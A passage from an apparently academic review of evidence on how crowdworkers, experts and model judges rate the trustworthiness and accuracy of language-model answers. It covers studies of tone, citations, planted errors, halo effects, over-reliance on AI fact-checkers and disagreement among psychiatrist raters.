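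The source flags have even less support. Forty of the 128 flags fell on answers that more than one reviewer had seen, and two reviewers each flagged a source on only six answers. Einarsson and colleagues therefore describe the 35% as the share of answers in which at least one reviewer objected to a source. This matters if the service uses the flags to block websites, because one student's objection is weak evidence for excluding a newspaper.

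### What one rating form can't show

None of the three projects had a comparison group that used a different form. No raters gave the same answers only an overall score, so the projects can't show that separate labels are more accurate than a single score. They also can't show how much the labels influenced each other. In all three, the same person judged trust and helpfulness in quick succession, so a good impression on one could raise the score on the other. A project could test this by giving half its raters only the trust questions and the other half only the helpfulness questions, then checking whether the two scores were still as closely related as when one person gave both.

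At Evrópuvefur, 35% of web answers had flagged sources, against 6% of archive answers, but this comparison can't measure how much less trustworthy web sources are. Reviewers could see whether an answer came from the archive or the web. They also had different reasons available for flagging each, and could flag an archive article only for being out of date. The review queue left more web answers unreviewed (100 against 25).

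Einarsson and colleagues ran one controlled experiment, in which they removed the list of trusted websites from the model's instructions. The share of citations to sites on the list fell from 21% to 12%. But the reviewers didn't rate any of those answers, so the experiment can't show whether the list made the sources more trustworthy. GopherCite's swapped quotations come closer to what is needed, because people rated them and only the evidence changed.

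Measuring how many errors raters miss requires planting errors, as in LongEval, because even a perfect control group wouldn't reveal the number. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) hid test claims among claims from long research reports and asked PhD-level specialists in the reports' fields to check them all. Four out of five hidden claims contained an error that the researchers had introduced and verified. The specialists labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, so they caught between 51% and 76% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the sound claims they got right.

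## Experiments on whether rated trust follows accuracy

Raters who overlook an error must be basing their trust on something other than accuracy. To find out what, researchers have varied an answer's tone, length or citations and measured how the ratings changed. These experiments are most informative when the facts stay the same or when someone checks them separately. Otherwise, a higher trust score could mean that the answer was better.

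### Confident and cautious wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether people miss more errors in answers that sound confident. Five models, all long out of date, wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made the models sound authoritative, sound cautious, use simple words or use technical ones. A fifth set of answers had no style instruction. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 answers for seven kinds of error and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 of those answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

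The table shows the share of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found the most errors in cautious answers and the fewest in assertive ones, whereas the researchers found the fewest in cautious answers and about twice as many in assertive ones. Even if all their flags were right, crowdworkers caught at most about 9% of the faulty assertive answers, compared with at most 57% of the faulty cautious ones. Complexity made little difference to how often crowdworkers flagged errors.

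The researchers' figures are less certain than the crowdworkers'. The 300 answers covered five styles, so each style had at most about 60. The percentages are consistent with 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 12 in 59 answers given with no instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that an assertive tone made the models less accurate. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer statements that could be wrong. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels weren't strictly unbiased.

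The aggregation rule probably widened the gaps. Each answer had about four raters and received the majority label, with ties scored as half an error. If each of four raters has a 25% chance of noticing an error, this rule records 16% of errors on average. If the chance is 10%, it records about 3%. A moderate effect of tone on individual raters could therefore look much larger in the combined labels.

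Crowdworkers may also have had little time to look things up. They earned 60p for checking a pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. Agreement scores did not reveal the problem, because raters who overlook the same errors also agree. In an earlier round, agreement on factual errors (AC1) was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues considered good.

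*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found a similar effect on readers' confidence. People were more confident in a model's answer when its explanation sounded surer or was longer, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Responding to tone is reasonable if a model hedges mainly when it is likely to be wrong, but in the 2023 experiment crowdworkers were most suspicious of the answers in which the researchers had found the fewest errors.

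### Citations that few people check

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Adding reference links raised trust, with no detectable difference between valid links and links that led nowhere. The wording of the answers stayed the same, so the links must have caused the increase, but the increase was significant for only three of the nine topics. Colouring the text to show the model's certainty lowered trust, even when some of the colours marked high certainty.

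Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask their own questions and rate the answers from 1 to 10. Answers with citations scored higher than answers without, but five citations scored no higher than one. Some participants got random citations taken from other people's questions, which still raised trust, but less than relevant citations did.

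That last difference is puzzling because, for most ratings, people could not have known whether the citation was relevant. Citations appeared as bare numbers until someone hovered over them, and people did so for only 9.77% of the answers that had any. The 42% who checked at least once may have become warier of later answers. The groups may also have differed by chance, since the analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave about ten.

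The general public shows a similar pattern when voting on which of two answers is better. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on answers from models with web search. They had a language model check the citations in about 800 conversations. In a model of users' preferences, the coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported their claims and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. These are correlations, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways.

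Researchers who compared answers to scientific questions were more discerning about citations. In *SciArena* (2025), they clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of these comparisons, controlling for length and content. When an answer's lead in citations rose by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the diversity of its sources raised that chance by 1.8 points. In a second dataset of 169 comparisons, raters penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. The raters in both datasets had research training and could open the sources, and either could explain why they were more discerning.

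### Explanations and highlighted errors

Łajewska and Balog tested whether explanations bring people's trust closer to the quality of a response. They recruited 21 crowdworkers, who compared pairs of responses to 30 questions. The workers indicated on a five-point scale which response they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with an explanation attached. There were three kinds of explanation:

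- Source attribution listed the passages behind a response.
- Factual grounding linked each statement to its source.
- Information coverage showed whether the response left out parts of the topic.

Workers trusted the better response more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. They switched from the worse response to the better one in 69 comparisons, 27 of them with factual grounding, 23 with source attribution and 19 with information coverage. There were slightly more switches with factual grounding than with source attribution, which Łajewska and Balog describe as having the strongest effect, but the difference is too small to rank the two.

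The workers' comments suggest that citing sources raised trust mainly on factual and technical questions, where it let them verify figures. On questions of opinion, several dismissed sources as unnecessary. Workers often trusted the worse response because it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on, so their trust ratings partly measured helpfulness.

However, the study didn't check whether the responses were accurate. A response counted as better if the system had written it from relevant passages with broad coverage, and as worse if it came from partly relevant passages or from the model's memory. A response written from memory can be correct, so a worker who trusted it wasn't necessarily mistaken.

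The explanations also came close to telling workers which response to choose. For example, one notice described the worse response as having no traceable origin. All the explanations were truthful, so the study can't show how people react to misleading ones. No group judged the pairs twice without explanations, so the effect of a second look alone is unknown. Six workers who completed every set of questions supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the results depend heavily on a few people.

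*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to rely on a model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Trust can also rise while an answer remains full of errors. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 104 IBM employees each. Participants read an answer with planted errors beside a source text that they were to assume was accurate. They rated their trust in the AI system, then rated it again after seeing the answer with colours or scores showing how well each part matched the source. In the first experiment, where about half the answer was wrong, average trust rose from 2.63 out of 7 to between 3.21 and 3.62, depending on the design. Five of the six designs also raised trust in the second experiment.

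This may be reasonable, because participants were rating the system, and a system that marks its own errors deserves more trust than one that doesn't. But in that case, the rating can't be used to measure the answer's accuracy.

Trust fell among the few participants who had first rated the answer as accurate (17 in one experiment and 13 in the other). Do and colleagues think the highlights helped these people calibrate their trust. They may be right, but people who give unusually high ratings the first time tend to give lower ones the second time, even without highlights.

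### Two raters and 180 claims

In *Beyond Belief*, two people rated 180 model-written claims from 1 to 5 for how trustworthy an average reader would find them. They gave the same score to 46.1% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.351. One rater's average was 3.53 and the other's was 2.75, so at least one of them misjudged the average reader.

The leniency difference explains only part of the disagreement. The ICC(2,1) was 0.39, and a rough calculation from the published spread of scores suggests it would have been only about 0.47 if both raters had been equally lenient. Agreement was much higher when two raters compared claims in pairs. They made the same choice for 174 of 200 pairs (87.0%), with a kappa of 0.786. One reason may be that comparisons don't depend on how each rater uses the scale, though the claims in some pairs may also have been easy to tell apart.

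The researchers asked models to write the claims as misinformation, but many of the claims probably weren't false. An audit of 150 claims that a model judge had accepted as credible and likely to be shared found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. The judge also accepted 120 of the 180 rated claims, so many of the low trust scores may well have gone to claims that were true or impossible to check. Without enough claims known to be false, the ratings can't show whether trust follows accuracy.

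### The halo effect

In the *halo effect*, a good overall impression, or one good quality, raises scores on other qualities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the term to Thorndike's work in 1920. A correlation between trust and helpfulness ratings doesn't prove a halo effect, because accurate answers may really be more helpful. A better test is to change one quality and see whether ratings of an unrelated quality also change.

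As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers that the models had written for a different request. These answers were irrelevant, but there was no reason to expect more false statements in them than usual. Raters still marked them more often as factually wrong and as contradicting themselves.

Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a poor first impression and then expected to find other faults. Some of the factual flags may have a simpler explanation, since "It holds 1.7 litres" could be true of a kettle but false of the vase that the user asked about. But that wouldn't explain the extra contradictions, because raters had to look for those within the answer.

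Li and Aral's trust measure shows that readers struggle to separate these judgements. Participants rated whether each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely a set of ratings moves together, was above 0.87, which implies an average correlation of at least 0.57 between the five ratings. Li and Aral reasonably treat this as evidence that the questions measure a single underlying sense of trust. But it also means that asking ordinary readers whether an answer is accurate mostly measures their general impression of it.

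### Which remedies researchers have tested

Giving raters evidence is the most tested remedy, but it works only if they read it. Do and colleagues showed participants a source text beside the flawed answer, and 84% in the first experiment and 88% in the second rated the answer's accuracy at or below the midpoint. Every participant saw the source, so it is unclear how much it helped. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people given retrieved passages or model explanations were still too confident when they were wrong, with an average confidence above 0.6 out of 1. Those given only passages were more confident when wrong than those given only explanations.

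Another remedy is to have raters judge every answer for accuracy before they judge any for helpfulness, or to use different raters for each dimension. Putting separate questions on the same form may not be enough, as Wu and Aji found with crowdworkers in *Style Over Substance* (2023).

Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 everyday questions at two lengths, with and without planted errors, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Then 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs, and Wu and Aji converted the votes to Elo ratings, the points system used in chess. When workers gave a single verdict on each pair, long answers with several major errors scored 1025 and short correct ones scored 970. With that gap, the long answers would be expected to win about 58% of comparisons against the short ones.

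Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. Crowdworkers still rated short answers with major errors almost as highly for accuracy (955) as short correct ones (963). But they gave all three judgments on the same form, so their impression of one quality could easily have influenced how they judged the others. The experiment shows that asking separate questions can fail to isolate accuracy, but it doesn't test whether judging each quality in a separate pass would also fail.

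Hosking and colleagues' data come closer to a test with separate raters. One group gave only overall scores, while another marked errors and then gave overall scores. The scores matched the error labels more closely when the same people supplied both. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that looking for particular errors changed how people judged the whole answer. But even without priming, people's scores would match their own error labels better than someone else's.

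The evidence of carry-over is stronger for model judges. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-4 scored several qualities of a summary in one output, and its scores for coherence and factual consistency correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human raters.

Researchers can use planted errors to measure how much a trust score depends on accuracy, though planting errors doesn't reduce bias by itself. A researcher could take correct answers, add one false statement to a copy of each, and write each version in both an assertive and a cautious tone. Each rater would see only one of the four versions of an answer. Suppose the average trust ratings were as follows.

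| Tone | All statements true | One false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Cautious | 3.4 | 3.0 |

In this invented example, the false statement lowers trust by 0.3 points on average, and the cautious tone lowers it by 0.9, three times as much. The false statement lowers trust in an assertive answer only half as much as in a cautious one.

Hosking and colleagues varied tone but relied on errors the models made themselves, while Wu and Aji planted errors but didn't vary confidence. Planting the same error in answers that differ only in tone would show whether tone makes raters miss it. The planted errors would need to resemble the models' real ones. Raters who miss an error as obvious as the ten cups of coffee will probably miss subtler ones too, but raters who catch it may still miss the subtler ones.

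### Why felt trust is worth measuring

People's trust in an answer is a poor substitute for an accuracy check, but it helps predict what they will do with the answer. Li and Aral argue that trust affects whether people adopt AI systems and how much they let them influence their decisions. In their experiment, people with more trust in AI answers clicked on them more and spent less time evaluating them. Ding and colleagues found that people who checked citations trusted the answers less. Both findings are correlations, but they fit the idea that trusting an answer partly means not checking it.

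Fact-checking alone would not have shown how Li and Aral's broken links affected trust. To find out whether an answer is likely to mislead people, researchers need to know whether it is true and how many readers believe it. They need raters who can spot errors to judge whether it is true, and raters who resemble the system's users, including those who would miss the errors, to measure how many believe it.

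## Comparisons of crowdworkers, experts and model judges

To find out which raters can spot errors, a study should give different kinds of rater the same answers and check their labels against a standard that none of them supplied. Few studies do both. In some, each group rated different answers. In others, one group's labels served as the standard, so that group's errors could not be detected.

### What experts and crowdworkers notice

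For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 specialists in seven fields, including biology, law and history. For each question, taken from Reddit, a specialist read two answers, chose the better one and explained the choice in a paragraph. The researchers compared 50 of these explanations with 50 by crowdworkers who had rated WebGPT, an OpenAI system from 2021 that searched the web before answering.

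Specialists mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their 50 explanations, and crowdworkers mentioned it in 20 of theirs. Completeness was a deciding reason in 12 of the specialists' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers were more likely to base their decision on conciseness or specific detail, and the two groups cited ease of understanding equally often.

But the groups saw different questions, with answers from different systems. Specialists had to give reasons, while crowdworkers could skip them. Crowdworkers also wrote about a third as much, so they had less room to give several reasons. They judged accuracy mainly by checking statements against evidence documents, so their comments were often about whether the evidence supported the answer. With 50 explanations per group, the gap in accuracy is too large to be chance (95% interval about 14 to 50 points), but the gap in completeness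 might be due to chance (−3 to 27).

Xu and colleagues conclude that experts are better judges of factuality. However, the study had no standard to check the facts against, so it shows only what each group noticed or thought worth writing down. That is still useful, because a rater who never considers accuracy is unlikely to judge it well.

Datasets that pool preferences hide such differences between groups of raters. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combines 1.3 million preferences from specialists, crowdworkers and votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. In a sample of about 5,000, coherence and completeness predicted the preferred answer best, and factuality had a moderate influence. But about 70% of the sample came from forum votes and only about 7% from specialists, so the result mostly describes what forum users upvote.

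### The same texts, two groups of people

The public dataset SummEval allows a cleaner comparison because three experts and five crowdworkers rated each of its 1,600 news summaries, scoring them from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including consistency with the article. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found almost no correlation between the two groups' average scores (0.01 to 0.07). A model judge, Qwen2.5-32B, correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts but at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers, so a researcher could judge it well validated or useless depending on which group's ratings they used.

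The crowdworkers agreed with one another, but their ratings can't be used to rank the 16 systems that wrote the summaries. A crowdworker's scores correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four. But which system had written a summary explained only about 1% of the variation in crowdworkers' scores, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. The article being summarized explained 11% to 16% of the variation in crowdworkers' scores, so they may have been responding to the story more than to the summary.

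Narayanan had no outside standard and doesn't claim that the experts were right. The experts also saw each other's scores before a second round, so the groups differed in procedure as well as expertise. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found a similar split on consistency, where alpha with the experts was −0.35 for the crowd and 0.65 for the model Gemma 3. On fluency, agreement with the experts was negative for both the crowd and the models.

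### What crowdworkers can rate for a few cents

For *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) recruited 420 crowdworkers through Prolific to compare answers to 65 search queries. Each query had six answers of about 250 words, three by paid writers and three by GPT-4o. Five workers compared the two answers in each of 1,352 pairs on seven questions.

| Which answer … | Alpha, all workers | Alpha, weakest workers removed |
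|---|---|---|
| looks at more aspects of the topic? | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| explains things in more detail? | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| better answers the query? | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| is easier to follow? | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| is better overall? | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| is clearer about how views fit together? | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| has a more consistent style? | 0.11 | 0.38 |

None of these questions covers factual correctness, which the researchers left out because checking it requires a detailed comparison with the sources. The third question, which they call "topical correctness", belongs to the helpfulness dimension.

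Gienapp and colleagues consider the labels reliable once they remove roughly the least competent quarter of workers. But they estimated competence with MACE, a statistical method that infers it from agreement among the workers' labels. Removing the lowest scorers therefore raises agreement partly because agreement determined the scores, a problem similar to the one with GopherCite's rater selection. The raw figures are a better guide to what new, unscreened workers would produce.

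On about a fifth of the pairs, workers reached no majority on most of the questions. Three of the researchers re-rated 30 of those pairs, and their alpha averaged 0.03. The answers in these pairs were probably too similar for anyone to tell apart. This expert check doesn't show whether experts would have agreed with the workers on the other four-fifths.

Agreement was higher when workers compared answers than when they rated them one at a time. For single answers rated on a four-point scale, alpha was only 0.21 even after the same correction.

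The main attraction of crowdworkers is their price, about $0.06 per judgment or $0.30 for a label based on five workers. Xu and colleagues paid $3.25 per expert comparison, but each one took 15 to 30 minutes and included a written explanation. The crowdworkers spent an average of 100 seconds on each pair, which is enough time to read two short answers quickly and answer seven questions, but not to check a fact.

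The researchers also had GPT-4o judge some of the pairs and scored its judgments against the crowd's labels. Alpha was between 0 and 0.16, and they conclude that model judges fail at this task. Noise in the crowd's labels can't fully explain the low agreement, because GPT-4o agreed least with the crowd on which answer gave more detail, one of the two questions on which the workers agreed most with each other. Its judgments on that question were also the least consistent when the order of the two answers was swapped.

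### Trained raters and GPT-4o on cited sources

Judging whether a passage supports a sentence takes less expertise than judging whether the sentence is true, so it should suit a model judge better. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained raters at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on answers from 45 systems to 36 queries. Both labelled each sentence as fully, partially or not supported, using only the first passage it cited. The raters labelled answers to 22 queries from scratch and saw GPT-4o's labels while labelling answers to the other 14.

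| | From scratch | GPT-4o's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published shares | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o saw more support than the rater | 30.8% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o saw less support than the rater | 13.2% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o chose full support, the rater none | 5.9% | 6.3% |

The two conditions covered different queries, so the 16-point rise in agreement can't be attributed entirely to raters seeing the label. If the label contributed, seeing it may have helped raters notice supporting evidence they had missed, or they may have accepted it to save effort. The strongest disagreements between raters and GPT-4o stayed at about 6%, which suggests that raters still overruled the model when it seemed plainly wrong.

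To find out who was right, another person labelled 537 of the disputed sentences without help. This person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the disputes from the first condition and with the NIST rater on 31%. For the second condition, the figures were 52% and 37%. If this person was always right, and GPT-4o and the NIST raters were right whenever they agreed, then in the first condition GPT-4o was right about 78% of the time and the raters about 70%.

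Both assumptions are generous. The outcome depends on one person's judgments. That person labelled half of the disputed sentences as fully supported, while the NIST raters labelled 47% as unsupported and GPT-4o labelled about half as partially supported. A stricter person might have agreed with the NIST raters. The labels from a second model, Llama 3.1, matched GPT-4o's even more often, but the two models may share the same tendencies.

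Thakur and colleagues describe different kinds of mistakes by human raters and GPT-4o. The human raters overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage, and some seemed to rely on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or labelled a passage as partial support when it only shared the sentence's theme.

Such errors matter less for comparing systems. GPT-4o's labels and the raters' from-scratch labels ranked the systems in similar orders, with a Kendall's tau of 0.88 to 0.89. This is because many errors cancel out over hundreds of sentences, and a judge that is equally lenient towards every system doesn't change their order.

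### Crowdworkers with an AI fact-checker

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used a more independent reference standard. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini "accurate" or "inaccurate", and their majority label was the reference. Crowdworkers then researched the sentences online and chose one of five labels: inaccurate, unsupported, disputed, accurate or not in need of attribution. The analysis counted every label except "accurate" as inaccurate, so a worker who found no source for a true sentence and called it unsupported was marked wrong.

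Individual workers matched the reference 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote matched it 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker with web search reached 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers' majority. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

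They then tested nine ways of showing workers the AI's output. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences for two of these and for unassisted workers. The 45% figure is estimated from the others in its row.

| What workers saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
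| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict followed it too readily. They gained 15 points when it was right and lost about as many when it was wrong. Neither explicit warnings that the AI could be mistaken nor a bonus for accurate work prevented this. Showing two opposing arguments avoided over-reliance but didn't make workers more accurate.

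Quoted evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, but a p-value of 0.023 is only modest support among nine comparisons. In a later round, more practised workers reached 82.7% on the full set without help, quoted evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the study's best result, 91.3% for the AI combined with a majority of evidence-assisted workers, because that round readmitted people from earlier rounds.

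Over-reliance is the better-supported finding, and it is a reason to be wary of the higher agreement seen in the TREC study when raters could see GPT-4o's label.

### Why a model can seem to agree better than people do

In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of people agreed 56% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive, while a model judge matched the majority 72% of the time. Some of that gap arises because a majority tends to be more accurate than a single rater, so a model exactly as good as one person would seem better than people when it is compared with the majority. Suppose three raters label statements true or false, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Any two of them agree on 58% of the statements, as in the GopherCite calculation, but the majority of the three is right 78.4% of the time. A fourth, equally accurate rater will match that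 majority 0.7 × 0.784 + 0.3 × 0.216 = 61% of the time, and this figure approaches 70% with a very large panel.

A model judge can often match the majority of raters without ever being right. Suppose every statement is fluent but false, and each rater independently has a 70% chance of accepting it. Two raters then agree 58% of the time, and the majority of three raters accepts 78% of the statements. A model that accepts every fluent statement would match that majority on 78% of them, although all its judgements would be wrong.

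A fairer baseline compares one person with the rest of the panel. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied it to ratings of software texts, such as programmers' notes explaining code changes. On half of these notes, six raters differed by two points or more on how well the note explained the reason for the change. Alpha among the raters was 0.40, while GPT-4's alpha with their median was 0.63. But when the researchers compared each rater with the median of the other five, alpha was 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant.

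Selecting disputed items adds a second distortion. *Beyond correlation* (2024) proposed reporting results separately for items on which people agree more or less. This is informative, but some items land in the disputed group because their raters happened to disagree, which lowers the raters' agreement but not the model's. On disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo led the human baseline by 0.43. When He and colleagues put a person in the model's place and selected the summaries on which the other two raters disagreed, that person led by 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for the other.

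Over all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below the fairer baseline, though for code readability the gap was within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not score consistently higher. These results don't prove that the models rated worse, because they were still scored against human labels, so a model that noticed an error everyone else had missed would lose points for it.

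A model can also match the average crowdworker score better than a single crowdworker does when the comparison is nearly fair. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.583 between OpenAI's o3 and the average crowdworker score for 900 chatbot responses, against 0.320 between one crowdworker and the average of the others. That makes o3 a good substitute for the crowdworkers, but the result doesn't show that their scores were right.

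*InsightPro* (2026) supports using GPT-6 Astra as a judge with the usual argument that the model agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other. Its scores for 72 research ideas correlated at 0.59 with those of three experts, whose scores correlated at 0.57 with each other. The comparison is fair if 0.59 is an average over individual experts. If it is the correlation with the experts' mean score, the fair comparison is with a fourth expert, who would be expected to reach about 0.67. The model also fell short on soundness, the closest of the six dimensions to a trust rating.

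Agreement between models is even weaker evidence. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges agreed with each other (alpha 0.41) far more than three people did (0.09), but correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the people's average. The paper concludes that the models follow a shared pattern of their own, which may be true, but the people's average was so unreliable that even a perfect judge could have reached a correlation of only about 0.48 with it. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), models agreed with people about as well as people did with each other, but the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, so a second model could expose only about a third of the first one's mistakes.

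### Many cheap raters or a few experts

Adding crowdworkers improves judgments of truth less than it would if their mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, a majority vote of five workers in the study by Jain and colleagues would have been right about 90% of the time. The majority was actually right 80.6% of the time, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Many workers evidently misjudged the same sentences, so money for extra crowdworkers is better spent on people who know the subject, or on giving raters evidence and the time to read it.

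A model judge can do some of that work, but it needs checking in each field. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found that a model's accuracy ratings were closer to those of mental health specialists than to those of dietitians. For support, trained raters or a model judge are probably good enough to rank systems if someone re-examines a sample of their labels.

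Judgements of completeness depend on how the question is asked. Crowdworkers agreed best on which of two answers covered more, but that comparison can't reveal what both answers left out. Noticing such an omission requires a person who knows what a full answer contains. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), human raters of health chatbot answers penalised missing information and subtle errors that model judges tended to overlook. A written list of required content makes checking for completeness easier to delegate, but doesn't make it automatic. In *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026), a model judge that applied such a rubric matched human labels 86.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.50.

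In the TREC 2025 results reported by Upadhyay and colleagues, the best automatic relevance judgments had an agreement of only 0.30 to 0.34 with human judgments. Ordinary raters are better suited than experts to judge usefulness, provided that they resemble the people who will use the system. An expert knows what the asker ought to hear but may misjudge how hard the answer is to follow. A project can also buy about ten labels, each from five ordinary raters, for the price of one expert comparison.

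Projects can also use cheap raters first and send the disputed answers to experts. In *CulturalRiddles*, people disagreed about accuracy on 27% of the answers that divided two model judges, 8.4 times as often as on answers where the judges agreed. But raters won't dispute an error they all miss, so experts also need to check a random sample of the undisputed answers.

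## Studies of disagreement among experts

Sending disputed answers to experts works only if the experts agree with each other, and often they don't. The results of two studies of this problem are more similar than they first appear. In one, three psychiatrists applied such different standards that one of them gave almost every response the same low score. In the other, which covered 186 physicians, it made little difference who did the rating.

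### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied model responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The messages varied in how severe the symptoms were and how openly the person described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote 90 responses each. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the codebook together and comparing practice ratings. Each scored all 360 responses on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them.

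| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Alpha | Average, rater A | Average, rater B | Average, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
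| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight ICCs are poor by Cicchetti's guidelines. Correctness, the factor closest to a trust rating, did no better than the rest.

The scores were closer together than the coefficients suggest. On average, a psychiatrist's score was 0.52 points from the mean of the three. For comparison, scores of 4, 4 and 3 give an average distance of 0.44, and scores of 5, 4 and 3 give 0.67. Most of the averages in the table are between 3.5 and 4.8, so a restricted range probably also lowered the ICCs.

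In Jafari and colleagues' table, psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602), followed by those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598), self-harm (0.566) and delusions (0.564). The other six topics ranged from 0.46 to 0.50. The paper describes disagreement as highest on suicide and self-harm, and seven of the ten individual responses with the most disagreement did concern those topics. By topic, though, the psychiatrists evidently found psychosis about as hard to agree on as suicide.

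Rater C had the lowest average overall (3.64, against 4.19 for A) but gave the highest scores on both harm factors. In Jafari and colleagues' codebook, a 5 for likelihood of harm means that the response has no harmful content or clearly discourages harmful action, so C saw the least harm while being the most critical of empathy and disclaimers. Jafari and colleagues read the harm scores the other way round, as a sign that C saw the most harm, and concluded that C had a single, consistently demanding outlook. C may still have had a coherent outlook, but it wasn't a consistently demanding one.

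### The dispute over disclaimers

The boundaries factor measures how clearly a response states the model's limits and recommends professional help. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses (92%) a score of 2, while rater A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5.

In interviews after the rating, C said a response earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The psychiatrists' wider priorities differed too. A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would keep the person engaged and lead them to seek help, and C about whether it suited people from different cultures. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the low agreement comes from different clinical philosophies, which more calibration wouldn't change.

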